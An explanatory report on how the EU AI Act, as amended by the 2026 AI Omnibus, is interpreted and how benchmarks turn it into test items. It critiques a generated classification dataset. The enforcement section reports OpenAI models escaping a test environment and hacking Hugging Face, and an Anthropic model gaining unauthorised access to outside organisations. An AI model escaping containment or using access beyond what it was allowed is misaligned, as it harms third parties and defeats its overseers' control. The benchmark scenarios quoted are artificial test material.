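# Testing AI models against the EU AI Act before courts have interpreted it

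## What the EU AI Act requires and how a benchmark turns it into questions

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. The Act bans a few practices and imposes heavy duties on systems in sensitive fields such as hiring, policing and medicine. It also requires some disclosure from chatbots and image generators, and has separate rules for the large models on which many AI products run. It imposes almost no duties on most other AI software, such as spam filters.

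Some researchers test whether a language model can read the EU AI Act and apply it to a product, while others test whether a model's own behaviour fits the Act's rules. Both kinds of test require someone to decide which answers are right, and by late 2026 almost no court had ruled on what the provisions mean.

A single product can illustrate most of the Act. Suppose a software company sells a bank a program that reads job applications, compares each one with the job description and gives recruiters a ranked list of the five best candidates. The program runs on a language model that the company licenses from an AI laboratory.

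### Roles, systems and models

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording of the definitions in Article 3. The article defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, and the screening tool easily meets this definition.

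The software company is the tool's provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the tool under its own authority in a professional capacity. A bank that commissions its own screening tool and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when someone uses the system's output inside the EU.

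The laboratory supplies a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. A model is only one component of an AI system. The Act gives the laboratory duties concerning the model, but not the ranking of applicants.

Classification often depends on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same language model can draft birthday poems in one product and sort job applicants in another. A test question that describes what a program does but not its intended purpose therefore omits a fact needed to apply the law.

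### Practices the Act bans

Article 5 lists the prohibited practices. The European Commission counts nine. Eight date from the original Act:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
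- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public spaces

The ninth covers AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It comes from the AI Omnibus, the European Union's amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation splits it into two prohibitions, points (ba) and (bb) of Article 5(1), which have both applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the rule by marketing a system intended for such material, or one whose design makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, without significant technical modification, and which lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The rule therefore does not ban every image model that could be misused. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making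 the material.

Several of the older bans have exceptions. For example, emotion recognition at work is lawful for medical or safety reasons. *Rebuilding the pyramid*, Gasiola's 2025 article on the Act's classification rules, argues that the Act does not clearly determine which category such a system then belongs to. Gasiola proposes deciding this by the reason for the exception. If the danger remains but another interest outweighs it, the system should be classified directly as high-risk. If the exception exists because the excessive danger is absent, the system should be classified from scratch.

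The screening tool appears nowhere on the list. A version that inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews would be another matter.

### High-risk systems and the way out

Article 6 has two routes into the high-risk category, one of which is through product safety law. Under this route, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third party to assess the product before sale. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The AI Omnibus narrowed this route so that a component that serves only convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

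The other route is Annex III, which lists the particular uses that count in each of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EU AIA draft guidelines on high-risk* (2026), point 4(a) covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", which fairly describes what the bank bought.

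Annex III is not the last word, though. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no way out for a system on the list; Parliament and the Council both wanted one that looked at the actual use. The result is Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This applies where the provider intends the system to do any one of the following:

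- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the Annex III uses

The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work.

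Whether the list of four conditions is exhaustive is also open to argument. Gasiola treats them as examples of situations without significant risk, which would leave room for a fifth. But Article 6(6) lets the Commission add conditions by a formal act, and that power would have little point if providers could already rely on conditions of their own. The exhaustive reading looks stronger, but no court has settled the question.

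The software company's best argument for exempting the screening tool is that it performs a preparatory task, since the program only suggests and a recruiter decides. The European Commission's *Employment* page, which gives examples from its draft guidelines, classes an almost identical tool, including the top five, as high-risk. Recruiters may override that tool's ranking, but its scores are a primary input to the decision. A tool that only organises the information in CVs into a searchable database is exempt. On a plain reading of the privacy law's definition, the ranking tool also profiles applicants, which would rule out the exemption more directly. The Commission's example does not mention profiling, though its example of a background-check tool relies on it.

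The same page exempts the CV-organising tool as a "narrow procedural" task but cites Article 6(3)(d), which covers preparatory tasks. Narrow procedural tasks are in point (a).

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. A provider that relies on one must document which condition applies and why, and why the system does no profiling, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The AI Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) warn of "risk hacking" in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, because providers who choose how to measure their own risk have a reason to measure it low.

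### What follows from being high-risk

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself, and the provider must do most of the work of meeting them. In outline, the software company that provides the screening tool must run a risk management process that identifies how the tool could harm applicants and reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level (Article 9). The tool's training and test data must meet quality criteria, which include checking for biases likely to lead to discrimination (Article 10). The tool also needs technical documentation from which an authority can judge compliance (Article 11), automatic logs (Article 12) and clear instructions for the bank (Article 13). People must be able to oversee it effectively (Article 14), and it must be suitably accurate, robust and secure (Article 15).

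The bank has fewer duties. It must make sure that people oversee the tool and monitor how it performs, and, like the provider, it must report serious incidents. Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a tool.

Bias testing shows how the articles depend on each other. To find out whether the tool marks down applicants of a certain ethnic origin, the company may need data on applicants' ethnic origin, which privacy law specially protects. Article 4a, added by the AI Omnibus, permits the company to process this data where doing so is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic data, would be enough.

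### Disclosure and general-purpose models

Article 50 covers transparency, including the principle that people should know when they are talking to a machine. Providers of generative systems must make their output identifiable as artificial, and deployers must label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. These duties depend on what a system does. If the software company adds a chatbot that questions applicants, the chatbot must disclose that it is a machine, and the tool remains high-risk.

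The laboratory that provides a model has duties under Articles 51 to 55. Article 53 requires it to document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. EU-OSHA (2024), the Union's workplace safety agency, lists the annexes that detail the documentation. Article 51 identifies models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable or most widely used ones. Their providers must notify the Commission (Article 52) and assess and mitigate those risks (Article 55). Article 54 requires providers from outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it.

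Article 25 connects the two sets of duties. The software company can hardly document a tool whose core it did not build, so the article requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the supplier will give.

### The pyramid is not in the law

Many people first see the Act presented as a pyramid with four levels of risk. The European Commission drew the pyramid and may have taken the idea from a five-level one that Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed in 2019. The European Commission's website now labels the levels unacceptable, high, transparency, and minimal or no risk. The Council of the EU still calls the third level by its older name, "limited risk".

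Limited risk is not a legal category. Gasiola points out that the Act explicitly defines only the high-risk level, and that Article 50 applies alongside the classification instead of forming a step in it. The pyramid also has no place for an Annex III system that Article 6(3) exempts from the high-risk level. The provider of such a system still has documentation and registration duties, so the system is not minimal-risk either. Gasiola puts these systems in a separate level, "non-high risk".

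Gasiola and colleagues deliberately leave out limited risk and count three levels, yet their next sentence says that systems with "high or limited risk" face mandatory requirements. If "limited risk" means that Article 50 applies, a screening tool with a chatbot is both high-risk and limited-risk. A multiple-choice question that offers the four levels and accepts only one then has no correct option for that tool.

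### The timetable after the AI Omnibus

The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. According to recital 40, the European Union delayed these rules because technical standards, guidance and the national authorities were late. The dates below follow the amended Article 113, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces in part, and match the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

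| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, governance bodies, most rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including Article 50; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The prohibitions in Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb); marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
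| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The postponed part includes Article 6, apart from the Commission's duty to issue guidelines, so in December 2026 the bank's screening tool is not yet high-risk, though it will be once the article applies. Even then, it may never face the full set of duties. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market before the new date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. People will argue about whether retraining the tool on a new year's applications is a significant change.

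The AI Omnibus changed the Act's content as well as its dates. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. It now calls for measures by providers and deployers to support the development of that literacy, so a test item written in 2025 may well have an answer based on the old wording.

### From the statute to test items

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems on the same tasks. Its answer key lists the labels or answers scored as correct. The screening tool produces four kinds of item, and each requires quite different work from whoever writes the key.

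Some items test knowledge of the text itself, such as which paragraph obliges a provider to document its view that an Annex III system is not high-risk. Anyone with the current text can check that the answer is Article 6(4). Many systems under test use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches relevant passages, here articles of the Act, and a model answers from them. RAG should help most with questions of this kind, provided the passages are up to date, since a copy of Article 6 from before July 2026 lacks three paragraphs.

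A classification question describes an AI system and asks which category it belongs to. For example, it might ask whether a program that sorts CVs into a searchable database is high-risk. Whoever writes the answer key has to find the right entry in Annex III, decide whether an exemption applies and rule out profiling. The Commission's draft gives an answer for this program. But if the database also showed recruiters the most relevant CVs first, the draft's two examples would suggest opposite answers.

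The next questions are about duties, such as what the bank that bought the ranking tool must do and what the software company must do. Once the category and the roles are settled, much of this can be read directly from the Act. But earlier mistakes carry over. A model that wrongly grants the exemption will leave Articles 9 to 15 out of its answer, and a scorer who looks only at the list of duties will count several errors where the model made one. These answers are usually free text, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's answers against given criteria.

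The hardest items ask whether a duty has been met. For example, the company's documentation might show that it trained the tool on ten years of the bank's own hiring decisions, that four in five of the people hired were men, and that it tested for differences between men and women but not between age groups. The item then asks whether this satisfies Article 10. The article requires the provider to examine its data for bias but sets no figure for how much imbalance is too much, so retrieving the text again doesn't settle the question. The answer key depends on the judgment of the person who writes it, and a different lawyer might reach another answer.

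## Who has interpreted the Act so far: courts, the Commission and standards bodies

If two lawyers disagree about whether the bank's hiring data satisfy Article 10, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question for every member state. As of December 2026, the Court had not interpreted any of the Act's duties. Anyone writing an answer key therefore has to rely on weaker authorities, which vary considerably in strength.

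### What a court has to follow

The articles and annexes of the Act bind everyone they cover. The 180 recitals that open the original Act explain what the legislators wanted, and a court may use them to choose between two readings that the wording allows. But a recital cannot create a duty or override an article. All the official language versions have equal force, which weakens any argument that depends on a single English word.

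The Court of Justice settles what the text means. A national judge who is unsure about a provision of EU law can pause the case and ask the Court, which answers with a binding preliminary ruling. The Court interprets the provision, and the national judge applies it to the facts. In a dispute over the bank's screening tool, the Court might explain what it means to influence a decision "materially" under Article 6(3). The national judge would then decide whether a ranked list of five candidates does so.

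EU law does not formally require the Court to follow its own earlier rulings, though it usually does. A preliminary ruling binds the national court that asked for it. Other courts follow it too, largely because of Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Under that article, a national court whose decisions cannot be appealed must refer to the Court any question of EU law that it needs to answer. VATupdate's *AG Bobek's opinion on the duty of national courts of last instance* (2021) lists three exceptions from the Court's 1982 CILFIT judgment. A national court need not refer a question if the answer could not affect the outcome, if the Court has already set a precedent, or if the provision is clear beyond reasonable doubt. A supreme court can therefore apply an existing ruling without asking again, but it must refer the question to the Court if it wants a different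 answer.

There is no precedent on the Act's duties yet. A supreme court that felt sure of its reading could still use the exception for clear provisions to decide an AI Act case without referring it to the Court of Justice.

Unless the Court limits a ruling's effect in time, its interpretation of a provision also applies from the date the provision took effect. A ruling in 2028 could therefore show that an answer key written in 2025 was wrong from the start, even if the Act's text had not changed.

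National court decisions carry less weight. They bind the parties and sometimes lower courts in the same country, but courts in other member states may ignore them. Decisions by national authorities carry even less weight because a court can annul them.

### Borrowing from privacy law

The nearest rulings concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). How far they help depends on how closely the two laws match.

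The Act borrows the GDPR's definition of profiling, so a ruling on what counts as profiling under the GDPR applies directly to the Act. Such a ruling could decide whether the screening tool remains eligible for an exemption.

More often the laws only resemble each other. In *SCHUFA*, decided in 2023, a German credit agency calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and a bank decided whether to lend, so the agency could say that it had made no decision. As EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* explains, the Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly on" it. The company that sells the screening tool similarly produces scores and leaves the decision to recruiters. If recruiters nearly always interview the top five candidates, *SCHUFA* supports the view that the tool materially influences the outcome. But the Court was interpreting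 a different provision with different wording, so this is an argument by analogy and a court could reject it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court held that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not a sufficient explanation.

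The privacy rulings are also incomplete. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores* (2025) describes an Austrian case in which a consumer association sued an online shop. The court asked EU judges whether the shop makes an automated decision when its system refuses "buy now, pay later" because of a customer's credit rating.

### The phone bill: C-806/24

The Sofia District Court made the first reference about the Act in November 2024, before most of the Act applied. Yettel Bulgaria, a telecoms company, had sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, the customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86(1) of the Act.

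Article 86(1) gives a person affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system and has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), lists 17 questions, seven of which mention the Act. The Bulgarian court asked whether a customer may learn which algorithm produced an invoice, and whether a judge may demand the source code. It also asked whether a judge must be able to review an automated decision, and whether lawyers or senior judicial officers "with high moral and ethical standards" must be involved when a trader uses automated decision-making. The other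 ten questions concern consumer law, such as whether the company could base its compensation claim on the standard monthly fee when the customer had agreed to a lower promotional one.

The Article 86 questions face several obstacles. Annex III does not list phone billing. Its section on essential services includes creditworthiness, but a program that charges people for calls does not assess whether they will pay. The billing program may not even be an AI system, because software that only multiplies minutes by a tariff does not infer anything. The dispute also arose before Article 86 applied. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the high-risk category, which the AI Omnibus has since postponed. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) concluded in May that neither this case nor the other Bulgarian one could succeed on Article 86 yet.

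Even a customer with a valid claim might not need the Act, because Article 86(3) limits the right to an explanation to cases where other EU law does not already provide it. If the invoice were an automated decision under the GDPR, the customer could rely on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* instead. That ruling suggests the customer would be entitled to a usable explanation rather than the source code.

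In July 2025 the same Sofia court sent a second reference in the same dispute. The Court of Justice rejected it as manifestly inadmissible on 18 December 2025 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). The referring court had given too little information, including about why it needed an answer and how the EU provisions related to Bulgarian law. The order therefore does not interpret the Act.

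It is less clear whether the original reference is still pending. Smith treated it as pending in May 2026, but national courts seldom refer the same dispute again while waiting for an answer, so the Court may already have rejected the original reference.

### The accident report: C-245/25

The other reference, also from the Sofia District Court, comes closer to a real classification problem. In a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers, DZI and Lev Ins, the court intends to rely on a report that an expert produced with software that, in the court's words, "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". The software was not intended for the EU market, but the expert adapted it to European standards and checked its results against professional knowledge.

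MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (January 2026) describes a reference about software that simulates a road accident from data that an expert enters. This is almost certainly the same case, because both references include the question of whether the software is high-risk and the odd question of whether EU cartel law stops a court from relying on a report made with software meant for another market.

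The Sofia court asked ten questions, which EU Law Radar summarises as three issues: whether the Act covers software that helps an expert rather than the judge, how much explanation Article 86 requires, and whether a court can ask such questions yet.

The relevant entry for classification is point 8 of Annex III, which covers systems intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. In EU Law Radar's view, a literal reading excludes the software, because the expert is not a judicial authority and bought it for "actuarial arithmetic". Recital 61 supports the opposite reading, because it justifies the category by the risk of bias, error and opacity, which is the same whether the judge or the expert runs the program.

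MLex's description somewhat strengthens the case for high-risk status. A program that reconstructs a collision helps to establish facts, which is much closer to point 8 than actuarial arithmetic is, and a court-appointed expert arguably works on the court's behalf. But classification depends on what the provider intended the software for, and a company that sells accident simulations to engineers and insurers has not necessarily designed them for courts. Based on the wording, "not high-risk" still looks like the better answer, but not clearly enough for a benchmark to mark "high-risk" as plainly wrong.

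The questions about explanation set out several versions of human oversight. The expert might only have to check the result against experience or adjust the software's default settings, or might have to account for every calculation. EU Law Radar points out that the last requirement would make proprietary software practically unusable in court, because no vendor would disclose so much. Article 86 may not govern the matter at all, since it gives affected people a right against deployers and does not regulate which evidence a judge may use.

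The Sofia court also asked whether it may refer questions about provisions that do not yet apply, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began earlier but still have effects. If the Court of Justice answers no to either question, it may never rule on classification. The facts also leave open whether the program is AI, because a program that "generates automated outcomes" may not be. EU Law Radar lists the case as pending.

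### National courts and authorities

National courts have begun to cite the Act when interpreting other laws. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court decided a photographer's claim against LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets for AI training. One issue was whether a website's ban on scraping, written in ordinary language, was "machine-readable" under copyright law. The court was inclined to think it was, and cited Article 53 of the Act in support, under which model providers are expected to use state-of-the-art technology to detect such bans. However, the court decided the case on another point, and Article 53 did not yet apply.

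No national authority appears to have published a decision applying the Act to a particular company. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a press release from late July, explains how supervision is divided. The AI Office supervises an AI system if its provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, and national authorities cover the rest. National authorities would therefore supervise the bank's screening tool, because its provider licenses the model from a separate laboratory. The Commission added that member states still had to ensure these authorities were properly designated and had enough resources.

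### Guidelines, codes and standards

The Commission's guidelines are the best available evidence on most practical questions. They do not bind courts, and the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines on prohibited practices that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The table gives the status of the main documents, based on the July press release for the two sets of draft guidelines.

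| Document | Status | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on the definition of an AI system | Final, 2025 | Not binding |
| Guidelines on prohibited practices | Final, 2025, so older than the bans in Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb) | Not binding |
| Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models | Final, July 2025 | Not binding on courts |
| General-purpose AI code of practice | Final, July 2025 | Voluntary way to show compliance |
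| Code of practice on AI-generated content | Final, 2026 | Voluntary way to show compliance |
| Guidelines on transparency (Article 50) | Draft in late July 2026 | None until final, then not binding |
| Guidelines on high-risk classification | Draft in late July 2026 | None until final, then not binding |
| Harmonised standards for high-risk systems | Late; first draft opened for public comment in October 2025 | Presumption of compliance once the Commission publishes the reference |

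The draft guidelines on high-risk classification matter most for benchmarks, because classification questions are so common. The original Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue them. An answer key that copies the Commission's example of a recruitment tool relies on a text that the Commission can still change. Smaller aids are also unfinished, such as a questionnaire for deployers who must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, updated in November 2026, mentions a consultation on the draft questionnaire.

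The weight a guideline deserves also depends on who will enforce the rule. The Commission enforces the duties of model providers itself, so its guidelines for those providers are a good prediction of what it will do. A national authority would decide on the screening tool, and it would probably follow the Commission, though it isn't required to.

The Commission also answers questions informally through a help desk, and these answers go out of date. One answer about AI agents gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which high-risk agents must meet additional requirements. That was correct until the AI Omnibus moved the date. A RAG system that fetched the page would state the old date as fact and cite an official source for it.

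Providers of general-purpose models can sign the code of practice written for them, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and point to it as evidence that they comply with the Act. A provider that does not sign has to show compliance another way. Breaking the code is not automatically a breach of the Act, so a test item that treats every commitment in the code as a legal duty has the wrong answer.

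Harmonised standards have the strongest effect of these documents. If the software company follows a standard whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that its tool meets the requirements the standard covers, though they can still try to prove otherwise. The Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* in 2016 that such standards are part of EU law, so it can interpret them.

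A standard on data quality could help with the bank's hiring data. It might specify which groups the company has to compare when it tests for bias, which Article 10 leaves open. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, were originally supposed to deliver their standards by April 2025. Their first draft to reach public comment covers quality management, so it would not have settled whether the missing comparison between age groups was required.

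### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), it can ask for source code, model weights and the same access that a provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the inspectors do.

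The evaluation unit is small for its task. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its staff at 36.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Recipients whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients. It left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

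In October a dispute arose over how far the Act reaches. That summer, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to the same report, as relayed in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. These requests may be separate from the August ones, since later reporting dates them to October.

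Lawyers doubted that the Act covers the incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which seems to cover the escaped models if they were still in that phase. The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for trials that a provider deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape does not fit that description well.

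The Commission's best argument comes from Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would add little if the Act did not cover anything before release. The opposing lawyers can reply that Article 2 sets the limits of the whole Act, so Article 55 cannot extend them. The Commission would have an easier case if the models were already on the EU market when they escaped, because the exclusion would then not apply. Its case would be hardest to make for a model that the company never intended to release.

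The requests for information do not resolve any of this. The AI Office asks for documents to find out what happened and whether there was a breach, and it can do so without committing itself to a reading of Article 2. The implementing regulation lets the Commission use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings. A company can answer a request without conceding that the Act applies, but it can be fined simply for ignoring one. The questions do show what the AI Office cares about. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, said that they covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, though that list should not be read as a set of legal duties.

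Before the Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Those findings would show, at least provisionally, how the Commission reads the provision. It could then close the case or adopt a decision, which the provider could challenge before the EU courts. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures even before it opens proceedings, if the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

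By early December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and could begin in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

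## Test cases generated from the text of the Act

Without court rulings, the most obvious source of correct answers is the Act itself. A research team can turn the Act's articles into rules and have a language model invent products that fit each rule, which produces hundreds of test cases without paying a lawyer to label them. In March 2026, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, most of them at the Greek national research centre Demokritos, published a dataset of this kind in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*. The group had tested an earlier compliance tool, described in *TAI Scan Tool* (2025), on only four scenarios, far too few to estimate how often it was right.

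### From articles to scenarios

The team started from the Commission's four-level pyramid, while acknowledging that the Act's provisions do not always use its labels. They tied each level to particular articles:

- prohibited: Article 5
- high-risk: Article 6 and Annex III
- limited risk: the transparency duties in Article 50 and the data rules in Article 10
- minimal risk: everything else

They then read the Act and drew two flowcharts that use a fixed series of questions to assign a system to a category. One covers the practices banned by Article 5, including the conditions attached to each ban. It includes only the eight original bans, because the dataset is older than the AI Omnibus. The other covers Article 6 and Annex III. The paper describes no flowchart for telling limited from minimal risk.

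The next step used one prompt for each risk level. For prohibited systems, the model receives the text of Article 5 and instructions to act as a legal analyst and write 100 scenarios that violate the article. The prompt also lists exceptions that no scenario may qualify for. One exception lets police use a system to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. Every scenario has the same fields, and the prompts discourage repeated domains so that the products vary.

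The team gave these prompts to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at a temperature of 0.15. A low temperature makes a model pick its most probable next word nearly every time, so a second run gives similar output. The team also hoped the low temperature would make the output more factual, but a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a correct answer.

The dataset has 339 scenarios: 70 prohibited, 86 high-risk, 84 limited-risk and 99 minimal-risk. A system under test can classify each scenario, find the relevant articles or list the duties that follow. A language model also generated the answer key for the last two tasks, which has about ten articles and ten duties per scenario. The fourth task, which has its own file, is to answer general questions about the Act, such as what its main purpose is.

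One of the prohibited scenarios looks like this, slightly shortened:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Role | Provider |
| Intended use | Hidden audio that nudges shoppers towards high-margin products without their awareness |
| System type | Subconscious influence engine |
| Input data | Audio, browsing history, purchases, demographic profiles |
| Domain | Retail |
| Related articles | 5, 10, 16, 27, 50 |
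| First duty | Stop any deployment immediately, because Article 5 prohibits the practice |
| Risk level | Prohibited |

The list of articles does not fit the label. Articles 10, 16 and 27 apply to high-risk systems, and good data governance cannot make a banned system lawful. Article 27, on assessing the effect on fundamental rights, does not address providers. A RAG system that returned only Article 5 would give the company the most useful answer, but it would match only one of the five articles in the answer key.

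The label is also less certain than it looks. Article 5(1)(a) bans subliminal techniques only if they materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The only harm mentioned in the scenario is that people buy expensive products, so the company could argue that the ban doesn't apply.

### How a RAG system scored

To demonstrate the dataset, Davvetas and colleagues tested a RAG system on the classification task. An embedding model turned the articles into lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings got similar numbers. The system rewrote each scenario as a search query and fetched the articles that matched it most closely. Mistral Small 3.2, a medium-sized open model, then read them and answered with a single word.

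The results use three measures. Precision for a label is the share of the system's answers with that label that match the key. If the system labels 100 scenarios prohibited and 86 of those labels match the key, its precision for that label is 0.86. Recall is the share of scenarios with that label in the key that the system labels correctly. A system that labelled every scenario prohibited would have perfect recall for prohibited scenarios but low precision. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is closer to the lower of the two.

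| Label in the key | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The system found 88% of the 84 limited-risk scenarios, or about 74. Its precision was only 0.51, so it must have labelled about 145 scenarios limited-risk, some 71 of them wrongly. It also missed about 70 of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios. More than 50 of these must have been wrongly labelled limited-risk, because the system missed only about 18 prohibited and high-risk scenarios in total.

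The system agreed with the key on 71% of the scenarios. If the key had treated limited and minimal risk as one category, agreement would have been between 87% and 92%, depending on where the remaining errors fell.

The paper's explanation is that Articles 5 and 6 spell out the upper two categories, while the Act does not clearly define the lower two. That is probably part of the reason. The query named the four labels without saying what "limited" or "minimal" meant, and the system could not look up the definitions in the Act. The query also asked for a rationale that considered ethics, privacy and civil liberties as well as law, which may have pushed the model towards the more cautious label.

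### Where the labels come from

Each scenario's label was set before the scenario was written, so whatever gpt-oss-120b wrote in response to the high-risk prompt went into the dataset as high-risk. A system's score therefore measures how often it recovers the authors' rule from the generated text. This is a measure of legal accuracy only if the rule is correct and gpt-oss-120b followed it. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) also uses generated documents, but legal experts labelled them afterwards.

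gpt-oss-120b did not always follow the rule. Article 5 bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, while the European Commission lists emotion recognition generally among the high-risk uses. The dataset labels a system that reads shoppers' facial expressions to trigger sales prompts as prohibited, and one that detects stress during online exams as high-risk. Going by the descriptions alone, these labels are probably the wrong way round. Another system adjusts a shop's lighting and music to shoppers' moods, and the dataset calls that one high-risk.

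Other scenarios contain wording that reveals the correct label. The domain field of many high-risk scenarios repeats the heading of an Annex III area, such as "Employment, workers' management and access to self-employment". Harmless products have domains like "Travel" or "Gardening", and many minimal-risk descriptions contain the words "rule-based", "template-based", "simple" or "basic". A classifier could do well by using this vocabulary, but a real company would not describe its product in the words of Annex III. The F1 of 0.85 for high-risk systems therefore probably overstates how well the RAG system would do on real product descriptions. Some of the rule-based programs may also not be AI systems under the Act, in which case none of the four labels fits.

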